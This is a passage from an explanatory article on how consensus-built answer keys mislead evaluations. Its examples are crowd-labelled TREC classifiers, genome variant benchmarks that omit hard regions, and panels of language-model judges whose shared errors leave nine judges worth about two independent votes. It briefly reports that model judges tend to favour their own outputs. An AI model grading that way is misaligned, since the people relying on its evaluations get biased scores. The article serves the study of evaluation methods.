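EM's key was no more accurate, at 69.2 percent, but it called only 560 documents relevant, which would cut the indiscriminate program's score to 56 percent. Raising the vote's threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, which Jung and Lease tuned with crowd labels, gave a key with the same scores as EM's. So a key's accuracy is not enough to predict how well it will rank classifiers, because a key biased toward one label raises the scores of all classifiers with the same bias.

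To see whether better keys give better evaluations, Jung and Lease built seven keys and correlated each key's quality with how closely its scores matched the experts'. The correlation was 0.71 for recall and 0.62 for specificity, but only 0.34 for accuracy. All seven keys were between 67.6 and 69.2 percent accurate, so there was little variation in accuracy to correlate.

### Predicting scores and predicting ranks

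The table gives the final results for the two methods that use no human labels beyond those used to build the classifiers. The last two columns show how many of the 45 pairs of classifiers each method put in the opposite order from the experts.

| Measure | Pearson, EM | Pearson, sampling | Tau, EM | Tau, sampling | Swapped pairs, EM | Swapped pairs, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 7 | 6 |
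| Precision | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 5 | 5 |
| Recall | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 | 5 |
| Specificity | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 11 | 11 |

Jung and Lease found sampling significantly better than EM at ranking classifiers by accuracy, though the difference is a single swapped pair. In their rankings, a classifier moves up for each rival it beats by a statistically significant margin and down for each rival that beats it, so near-equal classifiers often tie. Five classifiers, with accuracies from 68 to 70 percent, tied for first under the expert labels.

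The correlations for scores are very high on three of the four measures, while those for ranks are moderate. Pearson's correlation can be high even when every estimate is off, so an evaluator can't conclude from a correlation of 0.92 that a classifier with an estimated accuracy of 75 percent is really that accurate.

Tau is lower because most of these classifiers had similar accuracies, between 53 and 70 percent for all but C8. A key that is wrong on 31 percent of items can only guarantee the order of two classifiers whose accuracies are more than 62 points apart, and these ten span 33 points. A correct ranking was therefore not guaranteed, and a tau of 0.66 is reasonable.

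### The pull of one bad classifier

C8 also inflates some of these correlations. Pearson's correlation multiplies each classifier's distance from the average on one score by its distance on the other, so a classifier far from the rest counts for much more than its one-tenth share. If both methods score C8 far below the other nine, the correlation will be high almost regardless of how well they agree on those nine.

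With only ten classifiers, leaving out one or two can change a correlation greatly. Jung and Lease report each classifier's accuracy on two sets of expert labels, Waterloo's and NIST's, and the correlation between the two accuracies is 0.73. Without C8, it falls to 0.07. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from C4, which was 47 percent accurate on the Waterloo labels and 69 percent on NIST's. Without C4 as well, the correlation rises to 0.94.

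For the blind estimates, the table below shows the share of the variance in the expert scores (the summed squared distances from the mean) that disappears when C8 is left out.

| Measure | C8's score | Range of the other nine | Spread due to C8 | Pearson, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.37 | 0.53–0.70 | 72% | 0.92 |
| Precision | 0.25 | 0.52–0.68 | 84% | 0.98 |
| Recall | 0.14 | 0.75–0.91 | 94% | 0.99 |
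| Specificity | 0.60 | 0.23–0.64 | 5% | 0.59 |

A method that placed C8 as far from the other nine classifiers as the experts did, but had no information about those nine, would have a Pearson correlation equal to the share in the fourth column. For recall, that correlation would be 0.94. The three measures with high correlations are the three on which C8 scores far below the other nine.

The estimates did carry some information about the other classifiers. If C8 was an equally extreme outlier in both sets of scores, a correlation of 0.92 on accuracy across all ten classifiers implies one of about 0.7 among the other nine, which is decent but much lower.

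C8 marked as relevant only 14 percent of the relevant documents and 40 percent of the irrelevant ones, which is worse than guessing. Reversing all its labels would give an accuracy of 63 percent, ahead of three other classifiers. The team may have swapped the codes for the two labels, though it's hard to be sure from the scores alone.

### Which classifiers the vote picked out

Evaluators usually care most about the top of a ranking, and here Jung and Lease examined only EM. Its results depended heavily on the measure:

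| Place under expert labels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Third | 6 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Worst | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The numbers are the ranks EM gave those classifiers. (Jung and Lease's text puts the most precise classifier fifth instead of fourth.) EM's miss on accuracy is minor, since the experts' top three were tied. On precision, however, EM demoted C7, which led by two points.

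The perfect result on recall is less impressive because an evaluator could guess much of that order by counting how many documents each classifier marked relevant. A classifier that marks more tends to score higher on recall and lower on specificity, whichever answer key is used. The published scores imply that the classifiers marked between 270 and about 805 of the 1,000 test documents. Ranking them from fewest marked to most would put five of the 45 pairs in the wrong order on specificity, compared with eleven for either blind method.

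The classifier that came second on specificity but tenth in EM's ranking was almost certainly C8. It left 60 percent of the irrelevant documents unmarked, which tied it for second place, but also 86 percent of the relevant ones. EM ranked it too low on specificity, though it was a bad classifier overall. If the classifier was C8, four of EM's eleven swapped pairs on specificity involve it. The other seven equal the number of swaps on accuracy, so specificity may not be much harder to estimate than accuracy in a panel without such an outlier.

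Jung and Lease call the blind evaluation of outliers "surprisingly accurate". That is fair for the worst classifier, C8, but C8 was easy to spot. The Jaccard overlap between its relevant documents and those of each other classifier was between 0.02 and 0.13, while the other nine averaged 0.54 among themselves. Jung and Lease note that the overlaps alone don't show whether C8 is far better or far worse than the rest, and that they guessed it was worse. If C8 had been the only good classifier, a method based on agreement would probably still have ranked it last.

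The overlaps also show the popularity effect seen in the search engine studies. Aslam and Savell's method, which ranks systems by average overlap, would put C9, C2 and C5 on top. Those three marked the most documents relevant, but they ranked seventh, eighth and ninth on accuracy against the expert labels. C7, the most accurate, would tie for eighth on overlap. Jaccard overlap favours classifiers that mark many documents relevant, which makes the ranking misleading on this data, where the workers leaned toward "relevant".

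### What the crowd labels added

Jung and Lease also had labels from the track's labelling task, for which teams had recruited their own workers. They merged the teams' labels by majority vote and scored the classifiers directly against about 1,900 of the merged labels. They also trained a naive Bayes program on those labels to combine the classifiers' outputs into a better key.

| Measure | Tau, sampling (no crowd labels) | Tau, trained combination | Tau, direct scoring on crowd labels |
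|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Precision | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.43 |

Direct scoring helped most on precision, where it put one pair of classifiers in the wrong order instead of five. It helped a little on specificity and hardly at all on accuracy or recall. The trained combination gained almost nothing over sampling. This makes sense if the classifiers share their mistakes, because no weighting of their outputs can recover a label that all of them got wrong, while crowd workers might get it right. Crowd labels did not improve the Pearson correlations except on specificity, where direct scoring raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.67.

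But crowds also make shared mistakes, as the labelling task shows. Petri, Scholer and Sanderson, in *RMIT at the Crouwdsourcing Track of TREC 2011*, give two accuracy scores for seven teams, one against the participants' consensus and one against NIST's labels. The teams appear here under their TREC codes, with accuracy in percent.

| Team | Against the consensus | Against NIST's labels |
|---|---|---|
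| uogTr | 78.2 | 61.7 |
| MSRC | 77.0 | 65.0 |
| RMIT | 76.4 | 58.2 |
| BUPT-WILDCAT | 75.7 | 91.2 |
| uc3m | 72.0 | 72.3 |
| TUD_DMIR | 65.6 | 62.0 |
| GeAnn | 65.0 | 62.3 |

Of the 21 pairs of teams, 12 are in opposite orders in the two columns, a tau of −0.14. Under the consensus, the clear winner, BUPT-WILDCAT, came fourth, and the worst team, RMIT, came third. The two scores may cover different documents, which would explain part of the disagreement. According to NIST's list of runs, BUPT-WILDCAT had also screened its workers with extra expert-labelled sets and let them review the answers, so its labels may have been closer to NIST's than an ordinary crowd's.

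RMIT had also tried to control quality. It wrote 23 test sets of five documents each, all obviously relevant or obviously not, and stopped giving work to people who failed several. Workers got only 12 percent of these sets wrong. Such easy items can't show much about mistakes on hard ones, and Petri and colleagues suspect that the tests weren't good enough to catch the unreliable workers.

Vuurens and colleagues estimated the accuracy of their labels for the same task without any reference labels. Pairs of accepted workers gave a document the same label 66.9 percent of the time. If workers err independently, this implies that each is 79.1 percent accurate and a vote of five is 93.5 percent accurate. They concluded that crowd labels can replace expert ones.

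Vuurens and colleagues' own comparison with NIST's labels points to a lower figure. The accepted workers matched NIST on only about 67 percent of documents. At that accuracy, independent workers would agree with each other about 56 percent of the time, not the observed 67, so some of the agreement must come from shared errors. A majority vote of five independent workers with that accuracy would be correct on only about 80 percent of documents. Vuurens and colleagues estimate that roughly one in ten of NIST's labels is wrong. Correcting for those mistakes would raise the workers' accuracy to about 71 percent and the vote's to at most 86 percent.

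## Genome variants: a consensus reference compared with an independent one

In the cases so far, the answer key had an answer for almost every item, even when the voters were closely split. Genome researchers built a key that leaves out disputed items. Nearly all of its answers are correct, but programs are scored only on the parts of the genome that existing methods could already read.

### How a program finds a variant

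Most sequencing machines output a person's DNA as huge numbers of short fragments called *reads*, often 100 to 250 letters long. A program called an *aligner* finds where each read fits best on a reference genome, a standard human sequence of about three billion letters. Another program, the *variant caller*, examines the reads stacked over each position and reports where the person's DNA differs from the reference. A change of one letter is a *SNP*, a short insertion or deletion is an *indel*, and a change of 50 letters or more is a *structural variant*.

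People inherit two copies of most chromosomes, so a variant on only one copy should show up in about half the reads. If 15 of 30 reads have an A where the reference has a G, the caller reports a variant on one copy. If only two reads have the A, it usually treats those As as reading errors.

Repetitive DNA causes most of the trouble. A short read from a sequence with several near-identical copies in the genome fits all of them, and the aligner may place it at the wrong one. Every caller then gets the same misplaced reads, so the callers tend to make the same mistakes.

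An expert can judge the reads by eye at a few hundred positions, but not at three billion. The Genome in a Bottle consortium, hosted by NIST, therefore set out to combine many datasets into a benchmark for a few well-studied people.

### Arbitration instead of a plain vote

In *Integrating sequencing datasets to form highly confident SNP and indel genotype calls*, Zook, Chapman and colleagues (2013) built the first of these benchmarks for one woman's genome. They used 14 datasets from five sequencing technologies, with seven aligners and three callers.

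1. List every position where any dataset has even slight evidence of a variant, and work out the *genotype* there (the letters on the two copies) separately for each dataset.
2. Train a statistical model on positions where the datasets agree, so that it learns to recognise suspicious evidence, such as poorly aligned reads or a lopsided share of reads showing the variant.
3. Where datasets disagree, remove the most suspicious ones step by step until at least five times as many support one genotype as oppose it.
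4. Mark the position as uncertain if fewer than two datasets still agree, or if those that remain also look suspicious.
5. Exclude whole classes of difficult regions, including certain repeats and places with reported structural variants.

A majority vote would have counted all 14 datasets equally, so eight could have outvoted six. Nine of the 14 came from Illumina machines, so errors characteristic of those machines could have won the vote even if no other dataset shared them. Under the five-to-one rule, nine Illumina datasets can override one dissenting dataset but not two. A minority can also win if the model flags the majority's evidence as suspicious. But step 2 still relies on consensus, because the model learns what normal evidence looks like from positions where the datasets agree.

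The resulting key was very accurate where it gave an answer. It matched all 427 SNPs and 42 indels in a separate collection. Researchers had confirmed most of these variants with an older sequencing method. By comparing the key with DNA that another project had sequenced in separate pieces, Zook and colleagues estimated that it had at most one wrong simple variant per 30 million confident positions.

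To get this accuracy, they left out about 23 percent of the genome. The BioCreative organisers instead kept their most disputed articles and sent them to experts.

### What the omissions do to a score

Suppose the key omits a share *d* of the variants. If a program's error rate is *e*₁ on the variants in the key and *e*₂ on the omitted ones, then

true error rate = (1 − *d*)*e*₁ + *d* *e*₂

The benchmark measures only *e*₁. Programs do worse on the omitted variants, so the measured rate is too low. The benchmark can also rank programs in the wrong order. If the key omits a tenth of the variants, a program with error rates of 0.2 percent inside the key and 50 percent outside it has a true rate of about 5.2 percent. A second program with rates of 0.4 and 30 percent has twice the error rate on the benchmark, but its true rate is about 3.4 percent.

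Dropping disputed items also favours the voters. In the earlier panel of three independent voters, each 80 percent accurate, all three agree on 52 percent of items. A key made from only those items is 98.5 percent accurate, but every voter scores 100 percent on it, while an equally accurate independent outsider scores 79. This filter also doesn't remove shared errors. In the panel whose voters are all misled by one item in ten, keeping only the unanimous items lowers the key's accuracy slightly, from 86.9 to 86.2 percent, because the voters always agree on the misleading items. Step 5 matters because it removes regions where the datasets might agree and all be wrong.

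Zook and colleagues warned that leaving out difficult regions makes error rates look lower, and their own results give a rough idea of how much. They checked two sets of variant calls against a microarray, a chip that tests a fixed list of known SNPs. One set, from 250-letter Illumina reads, missed 1.53 percent of the array's SNPs overall but only 0.51 percent inside the confident regions. The other, from the company Complete Genomics, missed 2.89 percent overall and 1.45 percent inside. The array also has errors, and the confident regions may exclude some of them. But microarrays mostly test easy positions, so even the overall figures probably understate the misses.

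The benchmark omitted some variants that weren't especially hard to find. *Haplotype-aware diplotyping from noisy long reads* describes a set of variants that two methods found independently in long reads from two different technologies. Two short-read callers, GATK and FreeBayes, had both found 404,994 of these variants, but they were missing from the Genome in a Bottle truth set, even though both callers had contributed to it. These missing variants had about 2.1 transitions (A-G or C-T swaps) for every transversion (any other single-letter swap), which is typical of real variants. Random errors would give about 0.5.

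### A reference made from two unusual cell lines

To measure the bias properly, an evaluator needs a reference that doesn't come from the callers. Heng Li and colleagues published one in 2018, the *synthetic-diploid* benchmark. An evaluator can avoid callers by assembling a genome from its reads alone, but assembly programs have trouble keeping a person's two versions of the genome apart. Li and colleagues therefore used two cell lines, CHM1 and CHM13, that each carry only one version. They assembled each line separately from long PacBio reads, then combined the assemblies to represent a person whose two versions are both known.

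*Accuracy and efficiency of germline variant calling pipelines for human genome data* attributes the advantage to the reference using no Illumina data, which makes its errors less likely to coincide with those of short-read callers. Because the reference contains errors from the long reads, the paper recommends a looser matching rule that doesn't require the exact genotype.

*A multi-task convolutional deep neural network for variant calling* tested one caller, Clairvoyante, on both kinds of reference. At known variant sites it scored 99.51 percent on a Genome in a Bottle sample and 98.52 percent on the synthetic diploid, so its shortfall from 100 percent was about three times as large on the second. Across the whole genome the shortfalls were much closer, with scores of 94.88 and 94.02 percent. The version tested had been trained on the synthetic diploid's own variants, which should have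 helped it there. The samples differ as well as the references, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the reference.

The evidence on rankings is more reassuring for SNPs than for indels. *Accuracy and efficiency of germline variant calling pipelines* found that the neural-network caller DeepVariant was consistently best for SNPs on the synthetic diploid. *Systematic benchmark of state-of-the-art variant calling pipelines identifies major factors affecting accuracy* also places DeepVariant among the best on Genome in a Bottle samples, so the choice of reference doesn't seem to have changed the leader. For indels, DRAGEN scored best on one synthetic-diploid dataset and GATK on another. Because the best indel caller differs between two datasets with the same reference, it's hard to tell whether a consensus reference would distort the ranking.

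The *Systematic benchmark* paper also compared callers on six people outside the consortium's samples. Most callers disagreed with the others about as often as they did on the consortium's samples, and the paper concludes that its benchmark results are reliable. This support is weaker than it seems, because the check treats a variant that only one caller reports as a likely error. It therefore measures popularity, as the overlap scores did for search engines.

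### Filling in the hard regions

Bio-IT World's *Truth Challenge v2* (2020) quotes Justin Zook as saying that the 2016 benchmark relied mainly on short reads and excluded what was really difficult for them. The consortium then brought in longer reads. Wagner, Olson and colleagues report that release v4.2.1 covers 92 percent of the reference genome's autosomes (the chromosomes other than X and Y) for a man known as HG002, up from 85 percent. It also drops some regions that the previous version wrongly included. When they scored the same short-read calls against both versions, they found eight times as many missed variants with the new one.

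Li (2025), in *Finding easy regions for short-read variant calling from pangenome data*, notes that studies on the benchmark samples often report error rates below 0.5 percent, while two good callers run on the same person often differ by more than 5 percent. Wherever two callers differ, at least one is wrong, so their error rates must average at least about 2.5 percent. Li puts the rate across the whole genome closer to 5 percent. SNP error rates reached about 10 percent when measured against calls from a complete assembly of HG002 with no regions excluded, though some of those errors may be in the assembly. Li says the choice of confident regions arguably affects benchmark results more than the choice of caller.

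A patient's genome has no list of confident regions, so Li used 472 human genomes to find regions that are easy to read in nearly everyone. A laboratory can report which of its calls fall inside these regions, which cover 88.2 percent of the reference genome and 96.3 percent of the known disease-causing variants in a public database.

Early benchmarks left out many structural variants. According to *Challenges in structural variant calling in low-complexity regions* (2025), the older benchmark for HG002 contained 9,705 of them, and the newer one, based on the complete assembly, contains 29,131. Only 11,985 of these lie in regions that the older benchmark covered, so most of the increase comes from newly covered regions. Some of the rest arises because the newer benchmark counts two different insertions at the same location separately.

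### The complete genome and the programs it grades

Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues (2026) went further in *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics*, using HG002's whole genome, including both copies of every chromosome, as the answer key. Excluding one family of highly repetitive genes, their confident regions cover 99.9 percent of the genome, compared with 85.2 percent for v4.2.1. An evaluator can directly compare a test sequence with the person's own DNA, without first listing differences from a reference genome.

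An older assembly of HG002 had 66,544 errors when scored against the complete genome. Only 30,505 of them fell inside the confident regions of a variant benchmark made from the same complete genome. Scoring against that benchmark would therefore have missed more than half of the errors, even though the benchmark was recent.

The new key still depends on variant callers, but much less than the old one. Hansen and colleagues assembled the genome from long reads and then made 38,037 small corrections over three rounds. Many of the corrections proposed in the first round were DeepVariant calls, made from several sequencing technologies. In the first two rounds, volunteers inspected random examples from each batch, and the team applied a batch if the volunteers judged more than half of its examples correct. The team also used DeepVariant and related programs to help decide which regions to exclude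 as doubtful.

This could give DeepVariant a small advantage, mainly in comparisons among the best callers. In the regions that both benchmarks cover reliably, the corrections reduced the disagreements with v4.2.1 from 5,972 to 219. Sentieon's *2026Q2 Update Datasheet* (2026) reports 5,605 errors against v4.2.1 for the company's newest caller, so the corrections removed about as many disagreements as a leading caller makes errors. Hansen and colleagues inspected a random 20 of the remaining disagreements and found only two errors in the complete genome and one position where the cells themselves may vary, which suggests that the new benchmark is usually right where the two still differ.

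Their paper also contains a clear case of a reference favouring assemblies built from the same data. Merqury, a widely used tool, estimates an assembly's quality by checking whether short sequences from the assembly appear in a set of reads. Hansen and colleagues gave it PacBio and Element reads and compared its estimates with scores against the complete genome. Merqury overrated three assemblies built from PacBio data by 7.9 to 11.7 points on a logarithmic scale where ten points mean a tenfold difference in error rate, so it understated their error rates by a factor of about six to fifteen. It slightly underrated two assemblies that included data from another company, Oxford Nanopore. Merqury overrated the PacBio assemblies partly because it doesn't penalise missing sequence, but Hansen and colleagues also attribute this to a bias toward the PacBio data.

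They acknowledge a "bootstrapping problem" in which nothing else can confirm a result when only one technology can read a region. NIST listed draft variant benchmarks based on the complete genome as under evaluation in September 2025, while Sentieon's datasheet describes version 5.0 as newly released. Sentieon has already trained its caller on that version. Programs trained on an answer key can learn its conventions along with its correct answers, as the CALBC taggers did. A fair test of such a caller therefore needs a genome, or at least chromosomes, that its developers kept out of training.

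## Nine language-model judges compared with a hundred human annotators

Genome researchers could check their programs against data from a different kind of sequencing machine, but evaluators who use language models as annotators usually try to get independent labels by using models from several companies. Kohli measured how much independence this provides, using nine models and three sets of items, with each item labeled by 100 people.

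### Why evaluators use panels

By 2024, evaluators often had a single large model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, grade the outputs of other models. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), at the AI company Cohere, argued in *Replacing Judges with Juries* that this was slow and expensive, and that models tend to favour their own outputs. They replaced GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model graded alone, and the team combined the grades by majority vote when an answer could only be right or wrong, and by averaging when the judges gave ratings.

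The main test used three sets of factual questions. Cohere's human annotators and the judges each decided whether a model's answer contained the reference answer. Verga and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, as Krippendorff's alpha does. The panel scored 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87 on the three sets, and GPT-4 scored 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. GPT-4's prompt explained part of the gap, since telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on the first set to 0.73. The panel cost about an eighth as much to run, and its scores differed from the human scores by a more consistent amount across the tested models.

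The proposal depends on models from different companies making different mistakes, so that the majority vote corrects them, as in Condorcet's theorem for independent voters. Kohli tested this directly two years later.

### A hundred labels for each item

The items come from *natural language inference*, a task in which the annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items from three existing datasets. MNLI and SNLI use those three labels. In AlphaNLI, the annotator reads the beginning and end of a short story and picks which of two hypotheses better explains what happened in between.

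The labels came from crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, not from experts. Workers first had to pass a short test, which about 40 percent of applicants failed for MNLI and SNLI. One item in ten was a check with a known answer, and workers who got fewer than 75 percent of the checks right lost access to the task. The median time per item was 10 to 13 seconds.

A hundred quick labels can still correct a handful of earlier ones. In one SNLI item, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on, and the second states that she is listening to music. Three of the five original annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral, since headphones don't prove that music is playing. The new majority differed from the old label on 25 percent of SNLI items, 32 percent of MNLI items and 11 percent of AlphaNLI items. The first two rates are high partly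 because Nie and colleagues picked only contested SNLI and MNLI items, on which just three of the five original labels agreed, but used the whole AlphaNLI development set.

Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, with equal numbers from the thirds with the highest, middle and lowest human agreement. The panel had two models from OpenAI, two from Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. All nine got the same short prompt, ran at temperature zero and answered with one word. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common of the 100 human labels. On MNLI, the judges' accuracy ranged from 64.4 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 71.8 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and averaged 67.5 percent.

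### From error correlation to effective votes

Kohli recorded whether each judge was wrong on each of 1,000 items and computed Pearson's correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. On MNLI, the correlation averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs. Two judges that are each wrong on 32.5 percent of items would both be wrong on 10.6 percent if their errors were independent, and on 19.1 percent if their errors had a correlation of 0.391.

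Survey researchers have long had a formula for this kind of redundancy. Interviewing five people from one household tells a pollster less than interviewing five strangers, and the statistician Leslie Kish worked out how many strangers the five are worth. The same reasoning applies to judges. Suppose each judge's error list has variance *σ*², and every two lists have correlation *φ*. The share of *k* judges who are wrong on an item then has variance

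(*σ*²/*k*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*]

If *n* judges erred independently, that share would have variance *σ*²/*n*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives the *effective number of votes*:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Nine judges with a correlation of *φ* = 0.391 give 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. As the panel grows, this number approaches 1/*φ*, which is 2.56 here. Five of these judges give 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four add about 0.2.

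The formula treats all pairs as equally correlated, although on MNLI the correlations ran from 0.16 to 0.60. A method that doesn't need this assumption gave 2.16 effective votes. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the calculation on the same three datasets with 32 newer models and got 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00, so more than tripling the panel didn't help.

A panel with two effective votes can be more accurate than two judges. The number of effective votes describes how much the share of wrong votes varies, averaged over all items, while a majority verdict depends only on whether most of the votes on an item are wrong. In an experiment in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), a verification signal replaced one of seven judges of computer code. If at least five of the seven agree, replacing one vote can't change the verdict. When the vote was four to three,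 the signal raised accuracy by more than ten points. In a larger run with a weaker signal, the panel became more accurate while the number of effective votes did not measurably change. A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt had about 2.6 effective votes but beat every one of its members.

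### What independent judges would have scored

To express the loss as accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel whose members had the same strengths and weaknesses but voted independently.

1. Sort the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed.
2. For each judge and group, count how often the judge gives each label when the human majority is entailment, neutral or contradiction.
3. For each item, draw a vote for every judge at random from those frequencies, separately from the other judges' votes.
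4. Take the majority, check it against the human label, and repeat 10,000 times.

The table compares the simulation with the real panel. Accuracies are in percent.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Simulated independent panel | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 |
| Real panel | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 |
| Shortfall from independent voting, in points | 22.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 |

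The 94 percent for MNLI is about what nine independent judges would reach by voting if each were right 67.5 percent of the time. The right label would get at least five votes on about 87 percent of items. On roughly another 8 percent it would win with fewer, because the wrong votes would be split between the other two labels.

The three groups are meant to allow for items that are hard for everyone, but they accounted for only 7 percent of the shortfall on MNLI. Ten narrower groups accounted for 13.5 percent. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar human disagreement, which keeps the error rates but breaks any link between judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.06, and none of the 10,000 shuffles came near 0.391.

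Shared errors matter most when the judges all agree. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 29 of those answers were wrong, an error rate of 9.1 percent. Kohli puts the rate for independent judges at about 0.02 percent. Unanimity is still some evidence that an answer is correct, since the panel was right on 90.9 percent of these items and on only 63.1 percent of the rest.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports a similar problem when the reference is a measured result rather than an opinion. Its judges predicted the results of A/B tests, which show two versions of something to different users. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than they agreed with the real results. Sixteen votes were worth only 1.9 to 2.6 independent ones, and the paper warns against treating a unanimous vote as if each vote added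 evidence.

### The judges scored against their own vote

Kohli scored the judges against human labels. An evaluator without those labels might have scored them against their own majority, and the published counts of how the votes divided on MNLI are enough to calculate the result. The panel split nine to nothing on 319 items, eight to one on 178, and five to four on 116, among other splits. The share of votes on the winning side is the average judge's agreement with the majority. The same counts give the average agreement when each judge is left out of the reference and scored against the majority of the other eight, with ties broken at random. Kohli also lists the accuracy of each eight-judge panel, which shows how an annotator who always matched the human majority would score against that panel. The figures are percentages.

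| Annotator | Against the human majority | Against the panel's vote | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge | 67.5 | 80.9 | 76.9 |
| Annotator who always matches the human majority | 100 | 72.0 | 72.4 |

Scoring against the majority vote overstates the average judge's score by 13 points and understates the perfect annotator's by 28, which ranks the judge above the perfect annotator. Leaving out the judge's own vote removes only four of the 13 points. The rest comes from errors that the judge shares with the other eight, as in the earlier panel, where the same items misled every voter.

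An answer key limited to the items on which all nine judges agreed would be 90.9 percent accurate and cover a third of the data, and every judge would score 100 percent against it. The genome benchmark dropped disputed positions in much the same way.

### Other prompts, other tasks and other voting rules

To test whether panels share errors because they share a prompt, Kohli reran the MNLI items with different wording, with the labels in reverse order, and at a higher temperature. The number of effective votes stayed between 2.15 and 2.18, and the panel's accuracy stayed between 71.8 and 72.9 percent. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the effective votes to 1.94 and accuracy to 69.2 percent. Kohli suggests that the models' shared reasoning amplifies their shared errors.

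The judges also compared pairs of responses from RewardBench, which has a fixed right answer for each pair, so the results don't depend on a crowd's opinion about an ambiguous sentence. The panel was 92.7 percent accurate, compared with 95.5 percent for the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 99.5 percent for simulated independent judges. The nine judges amounted to 1.99 effective votes.

Choosing models from different developers, the main idea of the 2024 proposal, made the judges only slightly more independent. On MNLI, the average correlation was 0.44 between two models from the same company and 0.39 between two from different companies. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. A seven-judge panel with the best model from each company had only 1.93 effective votes.

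If the judges differ in quality, a better voting rule might recover some of the loss. Kohli tried the method of Dawid and Skene, which the gene contest's organisers also used and which estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone. Kohli also tried weighting judges by their accuracy against the human labels, and giving less weight to judges with correlated errors. Both kinds of weights use labels that an evaluator without annotators wouldn't have. Kohli set them on four fifths of the items and tested them on the rest. The table gives accuracy in percent.

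| Voting rule | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid and Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Weights from accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Weights from error correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |

The Dawid-Skene method did worse than a plain vote on MNLI. Its best result, on AlphaNLI, closed about a tenth of the gap to independent voting. Weighting the judges by accuracy changed little because their accuracies were too similar for the weights to overturn many verdicts. Weights based on error correlations closed a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI.

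Kohli concludes that the bottleneck is the correlated judges, not the algorithm. That is true of the rules in the table, but Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that it can't hold for every rule. In one of their examples, each judge votes yes half the time whatever the true label is, so no weighting of the votes can help. But the judges tend to vote alike when the true label is yes and mostly independently when it is no. The amount of agreement therefore reveals the label, and with enough judges a rule that uses it is almost never wrong. Real panels won't show such a clear pattern, but a model of the dependence between six language-model judges did better than the classical methods on three real tasks involving relevance, toxicity and summaries.

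### Ambiguous items and the crowd's majority

Some of the judges' apparent errors come from ambiguous items. One SNLI item describes a person gliding under a parachute, and the annotators had to decide whether the person is falling to safety. The hundred annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral. Whichever label the dataset records, a judge that gives the other answer is counted as wrong. Only 28 items in the three samples were exact ties, and reversing the labels of all of them changed the panel's accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Near-ties pose the same problem and are more common.

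Kohli drew ten of the human labels for each item at random and treated them as a panel of ten people. The panel amounted to 5.79 effective votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. Random draws can't copy each other's mistakes, so the shortfall from ten must come from the items. About half of any human panel is "wrong" on a contested item, and almost nobody is on a clear one. The formula for effective votes then gives average error correlations of 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16 for people, against 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33 for the models. By this rough measure, contested items could explain about a fifth of the models' correlation on MNLI and half of it on AlphaNLI.

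The simulated panel's 94 percent is therefore a harsh standard. It assumes that nine independent judges could nearly always find the crowd's most common label, even when the crowd was almost evenly divided. All nine judges missed that label on 51 MNLI items, including 36 from the most contested third. On 22 of them, no label received half of the human votes.

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four trained annotators label 500 of the MNLI items, with one or more labels per item and a written reason for each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged all the reasons without being told who had written them. After they withdrew the labels they no longer defended, an average of 1.5 labels per item remained. At least one label was a mistake on 38 percent of items. A judge that disagrees with the crowd's majority may therefore be giving another valid answer,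 and the crowd's labels probably contain mistakes too.

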